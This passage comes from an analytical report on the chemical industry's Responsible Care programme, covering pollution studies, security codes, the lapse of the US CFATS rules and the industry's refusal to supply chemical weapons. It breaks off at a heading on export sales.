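The Canadian programme has six codes with 152 requirements. The codes cover emergency planning and relations with local communities, research, manufacturing, transport, distribution and hazardous waste. Specialists from member companies drafted them, and a National Advisory Panel of twelve unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, commented on six or seven drafts of each. The original American programme had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. A security code came later.

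These codes mostly set out how a company should manage its risks, rather than setting limits on pollution or accidents. The American code on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement either by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

For the first decade, each American member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the CMA. Companies could move at their own pace as long as they reported some progress. In Canada, chief executives met every quarter in regional groups, where they compared their progress and had to explain any delays to their competitors. Large companies also helped smaller ones install pollution controls, despite some unease about sharing know-how with rivals.

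The part of the programme most visible to outsiders is its work with local communities. Companies must tell their neighbours about the hazards of a plant and coordinate their emergency plans with those of the local authorities. Many have set up advisory panels of residents, and American members gave thousands of plant tours. This was a considerable change for an industry that had believed few people knew or cared what it did. But in a 1995 CMA survey, 35 per cent of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was.

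The checks became stricter over time, and Canada introduced outside checks eight years before the United States:

| Year | Country | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Canada | Association adopts an optional policy statement |
| 1984–85 | Canada | Commitment becomes a condition of membership |
| 1986 | Canada | National Advisory Panel begins work |
| 1989 | United States | CMA adopts the programme and requires it of all members |
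| 1993 | Canada | Members must report emissions and audit themselves |
| 1994 | Canada | Outside teams begin to verify members' compliance |
| 1999 | United States | CMA decides that members must set at least one performance goal and report on it publicly |
| 2002 | United States | Members must obtain outside certification |

A member that falls behind mostly faces embarrassment and offers of help. The CMA's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote, about ten years into the programme. One CMA board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of penalties was partly due to competition law. Barnett and King report that new leaders later disciplined some members for lax behaviour.

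The Canadian association asked one company to leave because it would not carry out the public outreach requirements. Members that break the law are not automatically expelled. Tioxide was a member in 1995 when it received the largest penalty until then under Canada's federal environmental legislation. Association officials say that keeping an offender makes the programme look weak, but expelling it removes their influence over a company whose next accident would still harm everyone else.

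Courts may also give the codes some legal force, as those early lawyers had feared. A Canadian company accused of an environmental offence can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, and judges look at normal practice in the industry to decide what is reasonable. Moffet and colleagues therefore expected courts to increasingly hold chemical companies to something like the Responsible Care standard, but they had no clear case to support this. When an Alberta court ordered Prospec Chemicals to improve its management in 1996, it chose an international standard, ISO 14001, instead.

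### The problem of a shared reputation

Barnett and King compare the industry's reputation to a common pasture. A farmer who grazes too many animals on it gets the whole benefit but bears only part of the damage. Similarly, a chemical company that neglects safety keeps all the money it saves, but its competitors share the loss of public trust after an accident.

Suppose an industry has 100 companies of equal size. One of them could spend $1 million on safety equipment that would spare the industry $5 million in lost sales, higher insurance premiums and new regulation. The company's share of that benefit would be only $50,000, so on this calculation it would not buy the equipment. If all 100 reason the same way, the industry goes without 100 investments that were each worth five times their cost. A company that made up 30 per cent of the industry would receive $1.5 million of the benefit,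 so it would buy the equipment whatever the others did. This helps explain why very large firms such as Dow led the effort.

Some managers may also be willing to contribute their share if they are confident that their competitors will do the same. They hold back because they lack that assurance, not because they are selfish. A trade association can help by making participation compulsory for its members, but it then has to know whether they are doing what they promised.

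Optimists expect peer pressure to be enough to change how companies behave. They argue that chief executives do not want to admit failure in front of each other, that managers gradually absorb new ideas about what is acceptable, and that backward companies learn from advanced ones. If this is right, members should improve faster than non-members, and the worst members should improve most.

Sceptics expect poor performers to join Responsible Care to protect their reputations. Neighbours and customers cannot see how well a company runs its plants, but they can see that it is a member. Membership is therefore most valuable to companies with poor performance to hide, and once they have joined they have less reason to improve. If the sceptics are right, members should pollute more than other firms to begin with and improve more slowly.

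The better test of whether Responsible Care changes behaviour is how fast companies improve after joining. Dirty companies have the most to learn from the programme, so finding that they join would not settle the question. The programme's effect on improvement is hard to measure because companies chose whether to join, and any difference between members and non-members may have existed before the programme.

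### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 American chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They took emissions data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database in which plants report their own emissions, and weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and line of business. A plant counted as dirty if it emitted more than predicted, and as improving if it narrowed that gap from one year to the next.

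Companies in the programme were larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals than non-members. They also worked in dirtier branches of the industry and emitted more than similar firms in the same branch. From 1990 to 1996 they improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly difference was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the yearly changes varied), but unlikely to be due to chance.

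King and Lenox accounted for the companies' choice to join in two ways. They first adjusted for characteristics they could measure, such as size and past emissions, which gave the result above. They then used fixed effects, a method that removes any lasting difference between firms by looking at whether a firm's record changed when it joined or left. With this method the result was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left during those years, so it relied on only a few cases. They concluded that the programme had probably not sped up its members' progress, and were more cautious about saying that it had slowed it.

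Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. The decline sped up after 1990, but almost entirely among companies outside the programme. Their yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members. One possible reason is that Responsible Care drew critics' attention to the companies that had stayed out. If so, the programme helped reduce non-members' emissions, but this would make it look worse when members are compared with non-members.

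In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise the earlier study for relying on poor data about changes in plants' output. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but might enter 8 or 80. They also think that adjusting for measurable characteristics was not enough, because nobody could tell in advance whether the remaining differences made the programme look better or worse than it was.

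To solve this, they looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that had no direct connection with pollution at the plant they were studying. Economists call these instruments. For example, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join the programme, which would automatically enrol its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect pollution at the Louisiana plant. If plants enrolled in this way pollute more or less than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is the likely cause. Single-plant firms have no other plants, so for the full sample the instruments included whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

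In an early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, the programme had no statistically significant effect on the average plant's air pollution per employee. The economists later enlarged the sample to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms and found that plants in the programme released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside it. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of average reductions.

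The method assumes that the instruments have no other link with pollution, an assumption that statistical tests can support but not prove. A company that develops a cleaner process under pressure in New Jersey might well use it in Louisiana too. That would make the programme look better than it was, so it can't explain the bad result. Early membership of the association is a more doubtful instrument, because long-standing members may have had older equipment or differed in some other lasting way that the economists could not fully adjust for.

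The simple averages favour Responsible Care. Between 1990 and 2000, average air pollution per employee, weighted for toxicity, fell by 11.8 per cent a year at plants in the programme and by 2.6 per cent a year elsewhere. Statistical adjustment may reverse this result partly because members started out dirtier and had more to cut. A few extremely dirty plants can also dominate an average while the typical plant hardly changes. In the early version of the study, the programme's effect was more favourable at plants that had polluted heavily the year before, as it would be if the worst plants were learning from the others. But the estimated reduction was statistically significant for only about 1 per cent of participating plants.

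Findings on whether members did worse, and by how much, depend heavily on the sample and the method. The evidence is stronger that the programme did not make members cut pollution faster, because two research teams using different methods both failed to find such an effect. If the programme did slow them down, the reason is unclear. Regulators may have watched members less closely, or companies may have joined instead of spending money on cleaner plants.

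Both studies measured pollution, which is the subject of only one of the codes. Companies that had joined because of Bhopal may have worked harder on preventing explosions and leaks. A plant can become much less likely to have a catastrophe without changing its routine emissions, so these results don't show whether Responsible Care made plants safer.

### Did the programme protect the industry's reputation?

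Barnett and King asked whether Responsible Care solved the problem that had led companies to create it. They studied 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how the share prices of other firms with chemical operations moved over five days, adjusting for the overall stock market. Their sample contained 735 firms.

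Before Bhopal, an accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent on average. Between Bhopal and the start of the American Responsible Care programme, that loss rose to about 1.1 per cent, roughly the average loss for the companies responsible for accidents over the whole period. After 1989 the loss to other companies was negligible.

A before-and-after comparison alone would be weak evidence, since investors might just have forgotten about Bhopal. Barnett and King tested for a gradual fading of concern and did not find one. The government's emissions database, which began in 1987, may also have made investors less easily surprised. But the database covered members and non-members of the programme alike, while the improvement was concentrated in accidents at members. Before Responsible Care, an accident at a CMA member harmed other firms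 more than an accident elsewhere did, but afterwards it no longer did.

They also had to consider that members might have differed from other companies before joining. They used fixed effects, as King and Lenox had done, and a second method named after the economist James Heckman. The second method uses a firm's size, its concentration on chemicals and the emissions of its branch of the industry to estimate how likely it is to join, then uses that estimate to correct the comparison of share prices. The main results held under both methods.

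Members received no more protection from other companies' accidents than non-members did. In effect, each member paid to limit the harm its own accidents did to everyone else, and non-members benefited for free. It is puzzling that members stayed. Large chemical companies trade with each other, so they may be able to press their suppliers to take part, but Barnett and King had only anecdotes for this explanation.

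Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so they fall less after an accident if investors think boycotts, lawsuits or new laws are less likely to follow, whether or not the plants have become safer. Barnett and King suggest that the programme worked mainly through communication, with companies explaining their risks before accidents and releasing information quickly afterwards, so that each accident revealed less that was new. That would explain how Responsible Care could protect the industry's reputation among investors without reducing its pollution.

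Moffet and colleagues found general agreement that relations with people living near Canadian plants had improved, but a 1999 survey for the industry showed that the wider public still rated it no better than fair at limiting risks to health and the environment. Openness with neighbours is a real change in behaviour and helps people who might have to evacuate their homes, but it is also the least expensive kind of change for a company to make.

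### The industry's reply

The Canadian association answers its critics with its own figures. Its members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999. Emissions of known carcinogens fell by 72 per cent and discharges of heavy metals into water by 74 per cent. Output grew over the same years, so falling production does not explain the cuts. Members also reported fewer workplace injuries, and fewer and less serious transport accidents.

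These reductions are large, but they do not show what would have happened without Responsible Care. Canadian law was phasing out some of the chemicals concerned, and the government had introduced compulsory reporting of emissions and a separate voluntary scheme for reducing toxic substances. In the United States, emissions also fell steeply among companies that had never joined Responsible Care. The Canadian figures cover only the association's members, so they cannot be used to compare members with non-members.

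Moffet and colleagues still give the programme some of the credit. Members and outside observers told them that it had spread the cuts across all the companies, when otherwise only a few leaders might have made them. The Canadian programme also had stronger checks than the American one in the 1990s, so it may have achieved more. But interviews with people who know a programme well are weaker evidence than a comparison with similar companies outside it.

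Critics in Canada had a different complaint, that the industry was using the programme's success to resist regulation. The association had long said that voluntary programmes needed a government willing to regulate, yet it lobbied against stronger federal powers over toxic substances and cited Responsible Care as a reason not to regulate its members. Preventing new rules had been one of the programme's aims from the beginning. A company can sincerely want both fewer accidents and fewer laws, but wanting fewer laws gives an association a reason to announce success before anyone has checked.

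### Does outside certification help?

King and Lenox argued that self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate each company and bring about penalties. Their example was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute twice passed a critical assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Peer pressure works differently when companies know that a regulator can close a plant. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, which made cooperation easier.

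Canada's verification teams, introduced in 1994, have some of the independence that King and Lenox wanted. Each team consists of industry experts, a representative of the National Advisory Panel and a resident of the local community. The team interviews managers, suppliers, customers and neighbours as well as visiting the site, and a new team visits every three years. However, the verifiers are not licensed auditors like those who check a company's accounts, and they mainly judge whether the company has a sound management system, without measuring its performance.

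The American requirement of 2002 also concerns conformity with a technical standard. The most obvious weakness of the original programme was that a company could sign the commitments and then do nothing. Certification should expose such a company, but it is less likely to expose one that has all the right procedures and still pollutes more than its competitors. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study of pulp and paper mills in Quebec in which plants certified under ISO 14001, which outside auditors check, went on to pollute more than comparable plants without it. The study covered a different industry and standard, but it is a reason not to assume that certification means lower emissions.

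The American studies of pollution and share prices cover no years after 2001, so their poor results for pollution apply to a programme without compulsory outside checks. It would be unfair to apply those results to today's members or to assume that certification solved the problem. The same government database still records emissions from members and non-members, so researchers can use it to test whether the compulsory certification introduced in 2002 worked. If it did, members' pollution should have fallen faster after that date than pollution from similar plants outside the programme, and companies whose earlier self-assessments had been too generous should have improved the most.

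## Can voluntary codes protect chemicals against theft and attack?

A voluntary code can get large chemical companies to look for weak points in their security and pay to fix them. It does not bind companies outside the association, and no association can check workers against a government's terrorist watchlist. The United States relied mainly on such codes until 2007, when a federal programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), made security compulsory at high-risk sites. Congress let it lapse in July 2023. Nobody has measured what happened to security at the sites CFATS had covered, so the lapse has not shown how well the codes work without a law.

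### Safety, security and verification

Chemical safety means preventing accidents, such as a leak from a corroded valve. Chemical security means protecting against people who intend harm, such as a thief who takes a drum from a warehouse, a buyer who lies about what a chemical is for, or an attacker who blows up a storage tank. OPCW inspections instead check whether states are using their chemical industry to make weapons.

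A plant that does well on treaty compliance, safety or security can still do badly on the others. An OPCW inspector at a thiodiglycol plant would check that the year's tonnages add up, but not whether the gates are locked. Safety and security can also conflict. Telling neighbours what is in the tanks helps them prepare for an accident, but it could also help someone plan an attack.

Specialists do not fully agree on the purpose of chemical security. *Expert Workshop on International Chemical Security Coordination* (2017), the OPCW's summary of a 2017 meeting of 24 experts in The Hague, reports that most of them wanted mainly to keep chemicals from people who would use them as weapons, while others were more concerned with preventing economic loss. The two aims often lead to the same measures, but a company worried about losses may guard its most expensive equipment rather than the cheap drum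 of chemicals a terrorist may want.

### The Responsible Care Security Code

The American Chemistry Council (ACC) adopted the Responsible Care Security Code in June 2002, nine months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and made it compulsory for members. Its 13 management practices covered plants, computer systems and the distribution of chemicals. The ACC's *Implementation Guide for Responsible Care® Security Code of Management Practices* (2002) explains how companies should apply the code to their sites.

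A company began by sorting its sites into four tiers. For each process already subject to federal rules on preventing major accidents, it imagined the worst attack, scored its difficulty, its severity and the attractiveness of the target from 1 to 4 each, and added the three scores. The site's score was the highest total among its processes. Companies rated their other sites in a similar way, and the guide told them to include materials that terrorists could use to make weapons.

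The company then assessed its vulnerabilities. It could use a method from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, one that the Center accepted as equivalent, or one from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory. A team worked out how an intruder might get in, which layers of protection stood in the way, and what would happen if those layers failed. The team had to consider weaknesses outside the company's control, such as a neighbour's broken fence. The company chose security measures in proportion to the risk, and an outsider confirmed that they were in place.

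| Tier | Assessment due | Security measures due | Outside check due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest priority) | December 2002 | December 2003 | March 2003 (probably a misprint for 2004) |
| 2 | June 2003 | June 2004 | September 2004 |
| 3 | December 2003 | December 2004 | March 2005 |
| 4 (no harm expected off site) | December 2003, in a shorter form | December 2004 | None |

These deadlines were much tighter than any in the original Responsible Care programme. By October 2005, executives at 95 per cent of member companies had declared that their companies had a security management system in place, according to *Homeland Security* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

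The outside check was limited. Companies could ask firefighters, police officers, insurers or government officials to do it, and these people only confirmed that the company had installed what it had promised. They did not judge whether the assessment was sound or the measures adequate, so a company could pass with a poor plan if it carried the plan out. But the ACC also required periodic independent audits of members' security programmes. The US Coast Guard accepted the code as one way for chemical sites in ports to meet their legal security duties.

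The American Chemistry Council (ACC) revised the code in 2021, reducing the 13 practices to 10 and putting more emphasis on cyber-attacks. The code remains compulsory for members, and the ACC's *Cybersecurity and The Chemical Industry* puts their spending under it at more than $17 billion. That figure comes from the association itself and does not show how much harder it has become to break into a plant.

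### Who was outside the code

In 2006 the ACC had 133 member companies with about 85 per cent of American chemical production capacity, according to a statement printed in Security Magazine. But an attacker does not need a large share of national capacity, and many dangerous stocks belong to businesses that make no chemicals, such as waterworks, refineries, paper mills, fertiliser depots and warehouses. About 15,000 American sites held more than a threshold amount of the chemicals most dangerous if released into the air. In 2005 GAO told Congress that about 1,100 sites were taking part in a voluntary industry scheme with outside verification. Even if all of these were among the 15,000, they made up only about 7 per cent.

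The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 160 members were mostly small businesses, adopted the ACC's code in December 2002. In October 2005 it switched to its own programme, which kept vulnerability assessments but required outside checks only at sites covered by the federal accident rules. The National Association of Chemical Distributors was stricter, and expelled 20 companies for failing to meet its requirements or pass verification. It enforced its rules much more firmly than the CMA did in the 1990s, but an expelled company still has its chemicals, and the association no longer has any influence over how the company guards them.

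Some trade bodies only recommended security measures, and many companies belonged to no trade body. In 2004 a chemical workers' union surveyed workers at 189 high-hazard sites. Only 38 per cent of those who replied thought their company had prepared effectively to respond to a terrorist attack. The survey is better evidence about American industry in general than about the code, because it was not limited to ACC members and workers may not know about every precaution.

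### Why the ACC wanted a law

Although the ACC had its own code, it urged Congress to create a national programme to ensure that chemical sites assessed and corrected their vulnerabilities, the trade magazine ISHN reported. By 2005 the Department of Homeland Security and the Environmental Protection Agency were also asking for legislation, because voluntary efforts did not cover the whole industry.

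The ACC's members had commercial reasons to want federal rules. They had spent an estimated $2 billion on security by then, while competitors outside the code could spend nothing. A successful attack on one of those competitors would probably have damaged the reputation of the whole industry, as Bhopal did. Companies also complained to GAO that they had little guidance on how much security was enough, and a federal standard would provide that guidance.

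The ACC opposed giving officials the power to make companies switch to less hazardous chemicals or processes, which specialists call inherently safer technologies. For example, if a waterworks disinfects with bleach instead of chlorine gas, an attacker who gets past its guards and fences has no tank of gas from which to release a poisonous cloud.

The case for requiring conversion is that the company pays for it, while most of the people it protects live outside the plant. A company may therefore reject a change whose benefit to the public would be well worth the cost. The case against is that some products have no workable alternative ingredient, and that a change can move the danger elsewhere. If a factory halves the chlorine it stores but uses as much as before, it needs more frequent deliveries, which attackers could target on the road. Officials would also need to know a great deal about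 a process to order a company to redesign it.

Under the Security Code, companies had to consider safer processes when they chose their security measures, but they made the final decision. GAO found mixed views on whether the law should go further. It recommended that the two federal agencies study how much security safer processes would add, and Homeland Security had reservations about doing so. A study could have helped to show which processes had affordable substitutes, and so how much companies were leaving undone.

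### How CFATS worked

Congress ordered security rules for high-risk chemical sites in 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security set up CFATS the next year. The department listed more than 300 chemicals that terrorists could release, steal or sabotage. Sites holding more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to report it in an online questionnaire, and officials used the answers to decide which sites were high-risk. By 2023 they had classed about 3,200 sites as high-risk, or 7 per cent of the roughly 45,000 that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026). The department ranked the high-risk sites in four tiers, with the most dangerous in the first.

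The owner of a high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, including ones on fencing, access, cyber-security and background checks. Federal inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order the owner to correct failures. They found incomplete or unmonitored alarm systems, badly labelled chemicals and missing background checks. Firefighters checking whether a company had kept its own promises might have missed all of these problems.

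The ACC got most of what it wanted. The standards set out what a site had to achieve but let the owner choose how, and officials could not require a safer process. But a site's risk rating depended mainly on how much of a chemical it held and at what concentration, so an owner could escape the rules by keeping less. This gave companies an indirect reason to adopt safer processes.

Even CFATS left out some obvious targets. Congress excluded public water systems and sewage works, many of which use chlorine. It also excluded sites covered by the maritime security law and sites belonging to the defence and energy departments.

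No voluntary code had an equivalent to the programme's terrorist watchlist checks. From 2015 at the most dangerous sites, and from 2019 at every site in the programme, owners had to have the government check workers and unescorted visitors against the list. The checks covered about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. Being on the list does not prove that someone was planning an attack, but a person with a staff pass can do more damage than an intruder. The checks cost about $500,000 a year.

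### The lapse of July 2023

CFATS always had an expiry date, which Congress had extended four times. HS Today's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* reports that the House voted 409 to 1 in July 2023 to extend the programme for two more years. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios (2023), and the programme's legal authority ran out before the Senate returned from its summer break.

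The trade publication 3E reports that the industry's own distributors' association had pressed Congress to renew the programme, and that both it and the ACC have supported bringing it back. The programme was still lapsed three years after Paul's objection, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. Paul now chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, which gives him more influence over any renewal than he had in 2023.

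The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that ran CFATS, can no longer require sites to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or carry out their security plans. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*, the agency estimated four months into the lapse that 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals and that 36,000 workers had not been checked against the watchlist. It had also missed hundreds of inspections. At the earlier rate of 13 matches in 500,000 people, those 36,000 workers would have included about one match. If workers continued to arrive at the same pace, eight or nine matches would have been missed by September 2026.

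### What the codes still cover

The Security Code still requires ACC members to assess and protect their sites, whether or not CFATS exists. But many of the 3,200 high-risk sites belong to other kinds of business. The six companies with such sites that GAO interviewed included an electricity and gas utility, a pipeline operator, fertiliser producers and chemical distributors. Some of these have codes of their own, but an owner with no code now decides alone what security its site needs.

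Companies cannot run their own watchlist checks on staff, because the government does not give private employers access to the list. The three trade associations and six companies that GAO interviewed all considered the loss of these checks their greatest security problem since the lapse. Chemical companies were asking for the government to check their staff, and GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary checks, but the department refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

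We know much less about whether fences, alarms and guards have deteriorated. By June 2026 CISA had not assessed how the lapse had affected security. GAO wanted to examine the old inspection records, but CISA no longer kept them in a readily reviewable form, which makes it very difficult to compare sites before and after 2023. GAO's report does not link any attack or theft to the lapse. This is only mildly reassuring, because attacks on chemical plants are rare and a few years without one would be likely even if security had worsened.

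The lapse is also an imperfect test of voluntary action. Owners still have the fences and cameras they bought under CFATS, and some may have kept up their standards because they expected Congress to renew it. Both would make voluntary security look better than it would have been without the law. The government also kept helping at first, moving about 100 inspectors to a separate voluntary programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. In 2025, however, the number of CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52, and the agency stopped most visits to assess sites. Any decline in security since then could be due to the loss of the law, the loss of advice or both.

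The ACC could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing the results of its members' security audits from before and after July 2023. If members had kept up their standards while similar sites without a code had let theirs slip, the case for voluntary codes would be much stronger. But that comparison would also require inspecting the sites without a code, and nobody now has the legal power to inspect them all.

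### India's programmes

The Indian Chemical Council, India's main chemical industry association, introduced a Responsible Care Security Code in 2019, 17 years after the ACC, and has been arranging vulnerability assessments at chemical companies. Its Nicer Globe programme tracks chemical shipments in real time and helps with emergencies on the road. American site inspections did not protect chemicals in transit. Tracking may quickly show that a lorry has left its route, but not what a customer does with a chemical after an ordinary delivery.

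The council also runs help desks, under the guidance of India's national authority, that explain the CWC to companies and help them file declarations electronically. In November 2024 it shared the OPCW-The Hague Award with an Algerian forensic institute, becoming the first chemical industry body to receive the prize.

The award is a sign that the OPCW values this work, but it is not an evaluation. The council's press release, in Chemical Market's *Indian Chemical Council Wins 2024 OPCW-The Hague Award* (2024), credits the help desks with increasing compliance and Nicer Globe with a "substantial impact" on transport safety, but gives no figures for either. Nearly 100 companies in the $220 billion industry have the right to use the Responsible Care logo. As in the United States, the smaller firms that most need help may be the least likely to take part.

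### The OPCW and chemical security

The OPCW cannot set security standards for plants. Each state is mainly responsible for guarding toxic chemicals against thieves and terrorists, and the OPCW offers training, advice and a place to meet. The industry has suggested that the OPCW should also reward companies that have good voluntary programmes. In *Remarks to the OPCW Nineteenth Session*, Mandery (2014), speaking for the ICCA, asked it to inspect Responsible Care companies less often, arguing that they generally perform better than others on health, safety and the environment.

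The American research on pollution gives little support to that claim. The proposal also confuses security with verification. A company may protect its chemicals well against thieves while its government uses the plant for a weapons programme. OPCW inspections are supposed to detect that kind of violation by a government.

Experts at the 2017 OPCW workshop thought large multinational companies were generally good at security. They were more worried about small and medium-sized firms, and about university and other small laboratories, which were often poorly equipped to keep intruders out. The big trade associations reach these firms and laboratories least.

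The experts also found that the organisations helping countries with chemical security seldom coordinated their work. Donors duplicated each other's projects or acted haphazardly, and governments had little commitment to continuing projects they had not asked for. The experts recommended a public database of the help available, shared tools for assessing threats, and a standing group of donors, companies and recipient countries under an international organisation, possibly the OPCW. They warned against copying one country's system everywhere, because what suits an advanced economy may not suit a developing one.

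## Why did the chemical industry cooperate?

The chemical industry cooperated for several reasons, which changed over time. Its bad reputation probably helped turn American companies against chemical weapons, which earned them very little anyway. Companies decided separately to accept inspectors, on terms that protected their secrets and exports. Drug and biotechnology companies also backed the Chemical Weapons Convention but resisted inspections under a proposed agreement on biological weapons. This contrast helps show which reasons mattered most.

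### From promoting chemical weapons to refusing to supply them

Some American chemical companies opposed the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s and were still promoting chemical warfare forty years later. They funded the Armed Forces Chemical Association, in which executives and military officers lobbied together for more spending. The Pentagon's yearly budget for chemical and biological warfare research rose from $35 million in 1959 to $158 million in 1964, according to HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?*, which summarizes research by the political scientist Karen Winzoski. In 1962 ten manufacturers signed contracts to develop defoliants such as Agent Orange for the Vietnam War.

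By the 1980s the large companies did not want to help make chemical weapons. The Pentagon was planning binary weapons, shells that hold two less dangerous chemicals in separate chambers and mix them into a nerve agent in flight. In December 1981 the Army invited bids to make ingredients for the nerve agent sarin and asked large companies whether they would produce a component of another, VX. Every large company it contacted refused. In 1983 the Senate provided $35 million for a government plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, but the Army still depended on old stocks of one sarin ingredient, thionyl chloride, which ran out in January 1990.

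Thionyl chloride is an ordinary industrial chemical used to make pesticides and plastics. The only two American companies that sold it were Occidental Chemical and Mobay, a subsidiary of the West German company Bayer. The Army needed 160,000 pounds by June to make nerve gas. Both companies refused to sell it, citing policies against sales that would contribute to the spread of chemical weapons (*Firms Balk at Selling Nerve Gas Element to U.S.*, Los Angeles Times, 1990), and nerve gas production stopped.

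The government could have forced the companies to sell under the Defense Production Act of 1950, and officials considered it. Winzoski believes the Pentagon held back because the companies would have used a court case to tell Americans that the Army, not the industry, was responsible for the weapons. That spring President Bush offered to halt production, and on 1 June the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1990).

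Winzoski probably goes too far in concluding that the refusal left Bush no option but to commit fully to disarmament, because Bush still had the legal power to force a sale. He had also proposed in December 1989 that both countries destroy most of their stocks, although he meant to keep producing binary weapons until a global ban took effect. The refusal is better evidence about the companies than about what caused the agreement.

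Refusing to make chemical weapons and letting inspectors into its plants were separate decisions for a company. The CMA had supported a ban since 1978, but its members did not have to think seriously about inspections until the 1980s. Some of the explanations below fit one decision much better than the other.

### A damaged public image

In "Opting Out of the Iron Triangle" (Nonproliferation Review, 2011), Winzoski argues that the industry changed its position largely to repair its public image. She draws on the view, from research into American regulation, that companies will support costly rules if these restore their reputation and raise their long-run profits. If this explanation is right, companies would have changed course after bad publicity and chosen actions that the public would notice.

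Chemical companies had plenty of bad publicity. In the late 1960s, students protested against recruiters from Dow because the company made napalm. In 1970, the environmental damage from herbicides in Vietnam became widely known, and the Pentagon stopped buying them. The process for making one ingredient of Agent Orange also produced a highly toxic dioxin, which researchers linked to cancers and, in animals, to birth defects. In the 1970s, families at Love Canal in New York State discovered that their homes stood near a chemical company's buried waste.

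Seven companies agreed in 1984 to pay $180 million to veterans exposed to Agent Orange and their survivors, although studies for the Pentagon had not established that dioxin caused the veterans' illnesses. The companies sued unsuccessfully to make the government share the cost. A board that remembered this would have been wary of another military contract.

The order of events only partly fits Winzoski's argument. The protests and the first revelations about herbicides came before the CMA backed a ban in 1978, but the Agent Orange settlement and the Bhopal disaster both came in 1984, three years after companies refused to help with binary weapons. These later events may have hardened the industry's position but did not create it. In 1990 neither Occidental nor Mobay cited possible liability as a reason for refusing, though a company worried about lawsuits might prefer not to mention them.

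Mobay had a more immediate worry about its reputation. German authorities were investigating its parent, Bayer, over sales to Iran of equipment that could help make chemical weapons, according to Newsweek's *A Chemical Reaction* (1990). Selling a nerve gas ingredient to the US Army during that investigation would have looked terrible.

The CMA's leaders did not say that they supported the treaty to improve the industry's image. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) reports that a CMA executive told a business audience in March 1997 that the treaty would protect trade secrets, impose no unreasonable burden and preserve exports. But a lobbyist would be unlikely to tell senators that his members needed better publicity, so the lack of such statements is weak evidence against Winzoski's argument. The executive also said that senators always seemed surprised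 that the chemical industry supported the treaty. Ratification was also popular, with 84 per cent of 1,000 American adults favouring it in a poll that Krepon and colleagues cite.

Winzoski relied heavily on trade magazines such as Chemical & Engineering News. They are a good record of what executives told one another in public, but in board meetings executives might have given more weight to costs or legal advice. More importantly, an industry can improve its image by refusing to make weapons and calling for a ban, without inviting foreign inspectors into its plants, so image explains the refusals better than the support for inspections.

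### Little money in weapons

The industry had little money at stake. American chemical sales reached $295 billion in 1989, while the government's latest offer for the whole binary programme was $124.5 million, or 0.04 per cent of one year's sales. Much of that would have gone to government plants. The Army's order for thionyl chloride was less than 1 per cent of the 18 million pounds Mobay could make in a year.

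But weapons had never been a large part of the business. Even if chemical companies had received the Pentagon's entire research budget for chemical and biological warfare in 1964, its peak in those years, the money would have equalled about 0.6 per cent of the industry's 1960 sales of $27.7 billion. Companies lobbied for it anyway. Because the revenue was small, they could give up weapons work with little loss once they had some other reason to, but that doesn't explain why they wanted the work in the 1960s and not in the 1980s.

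Weapons contracts also have little to do with inspections. OPCW inspectors visit plants that make pesticides, plastics and medicines, which are the industry's main business, so a company with no interest in weapons contracts could still have objected to inspections.

### Export sales

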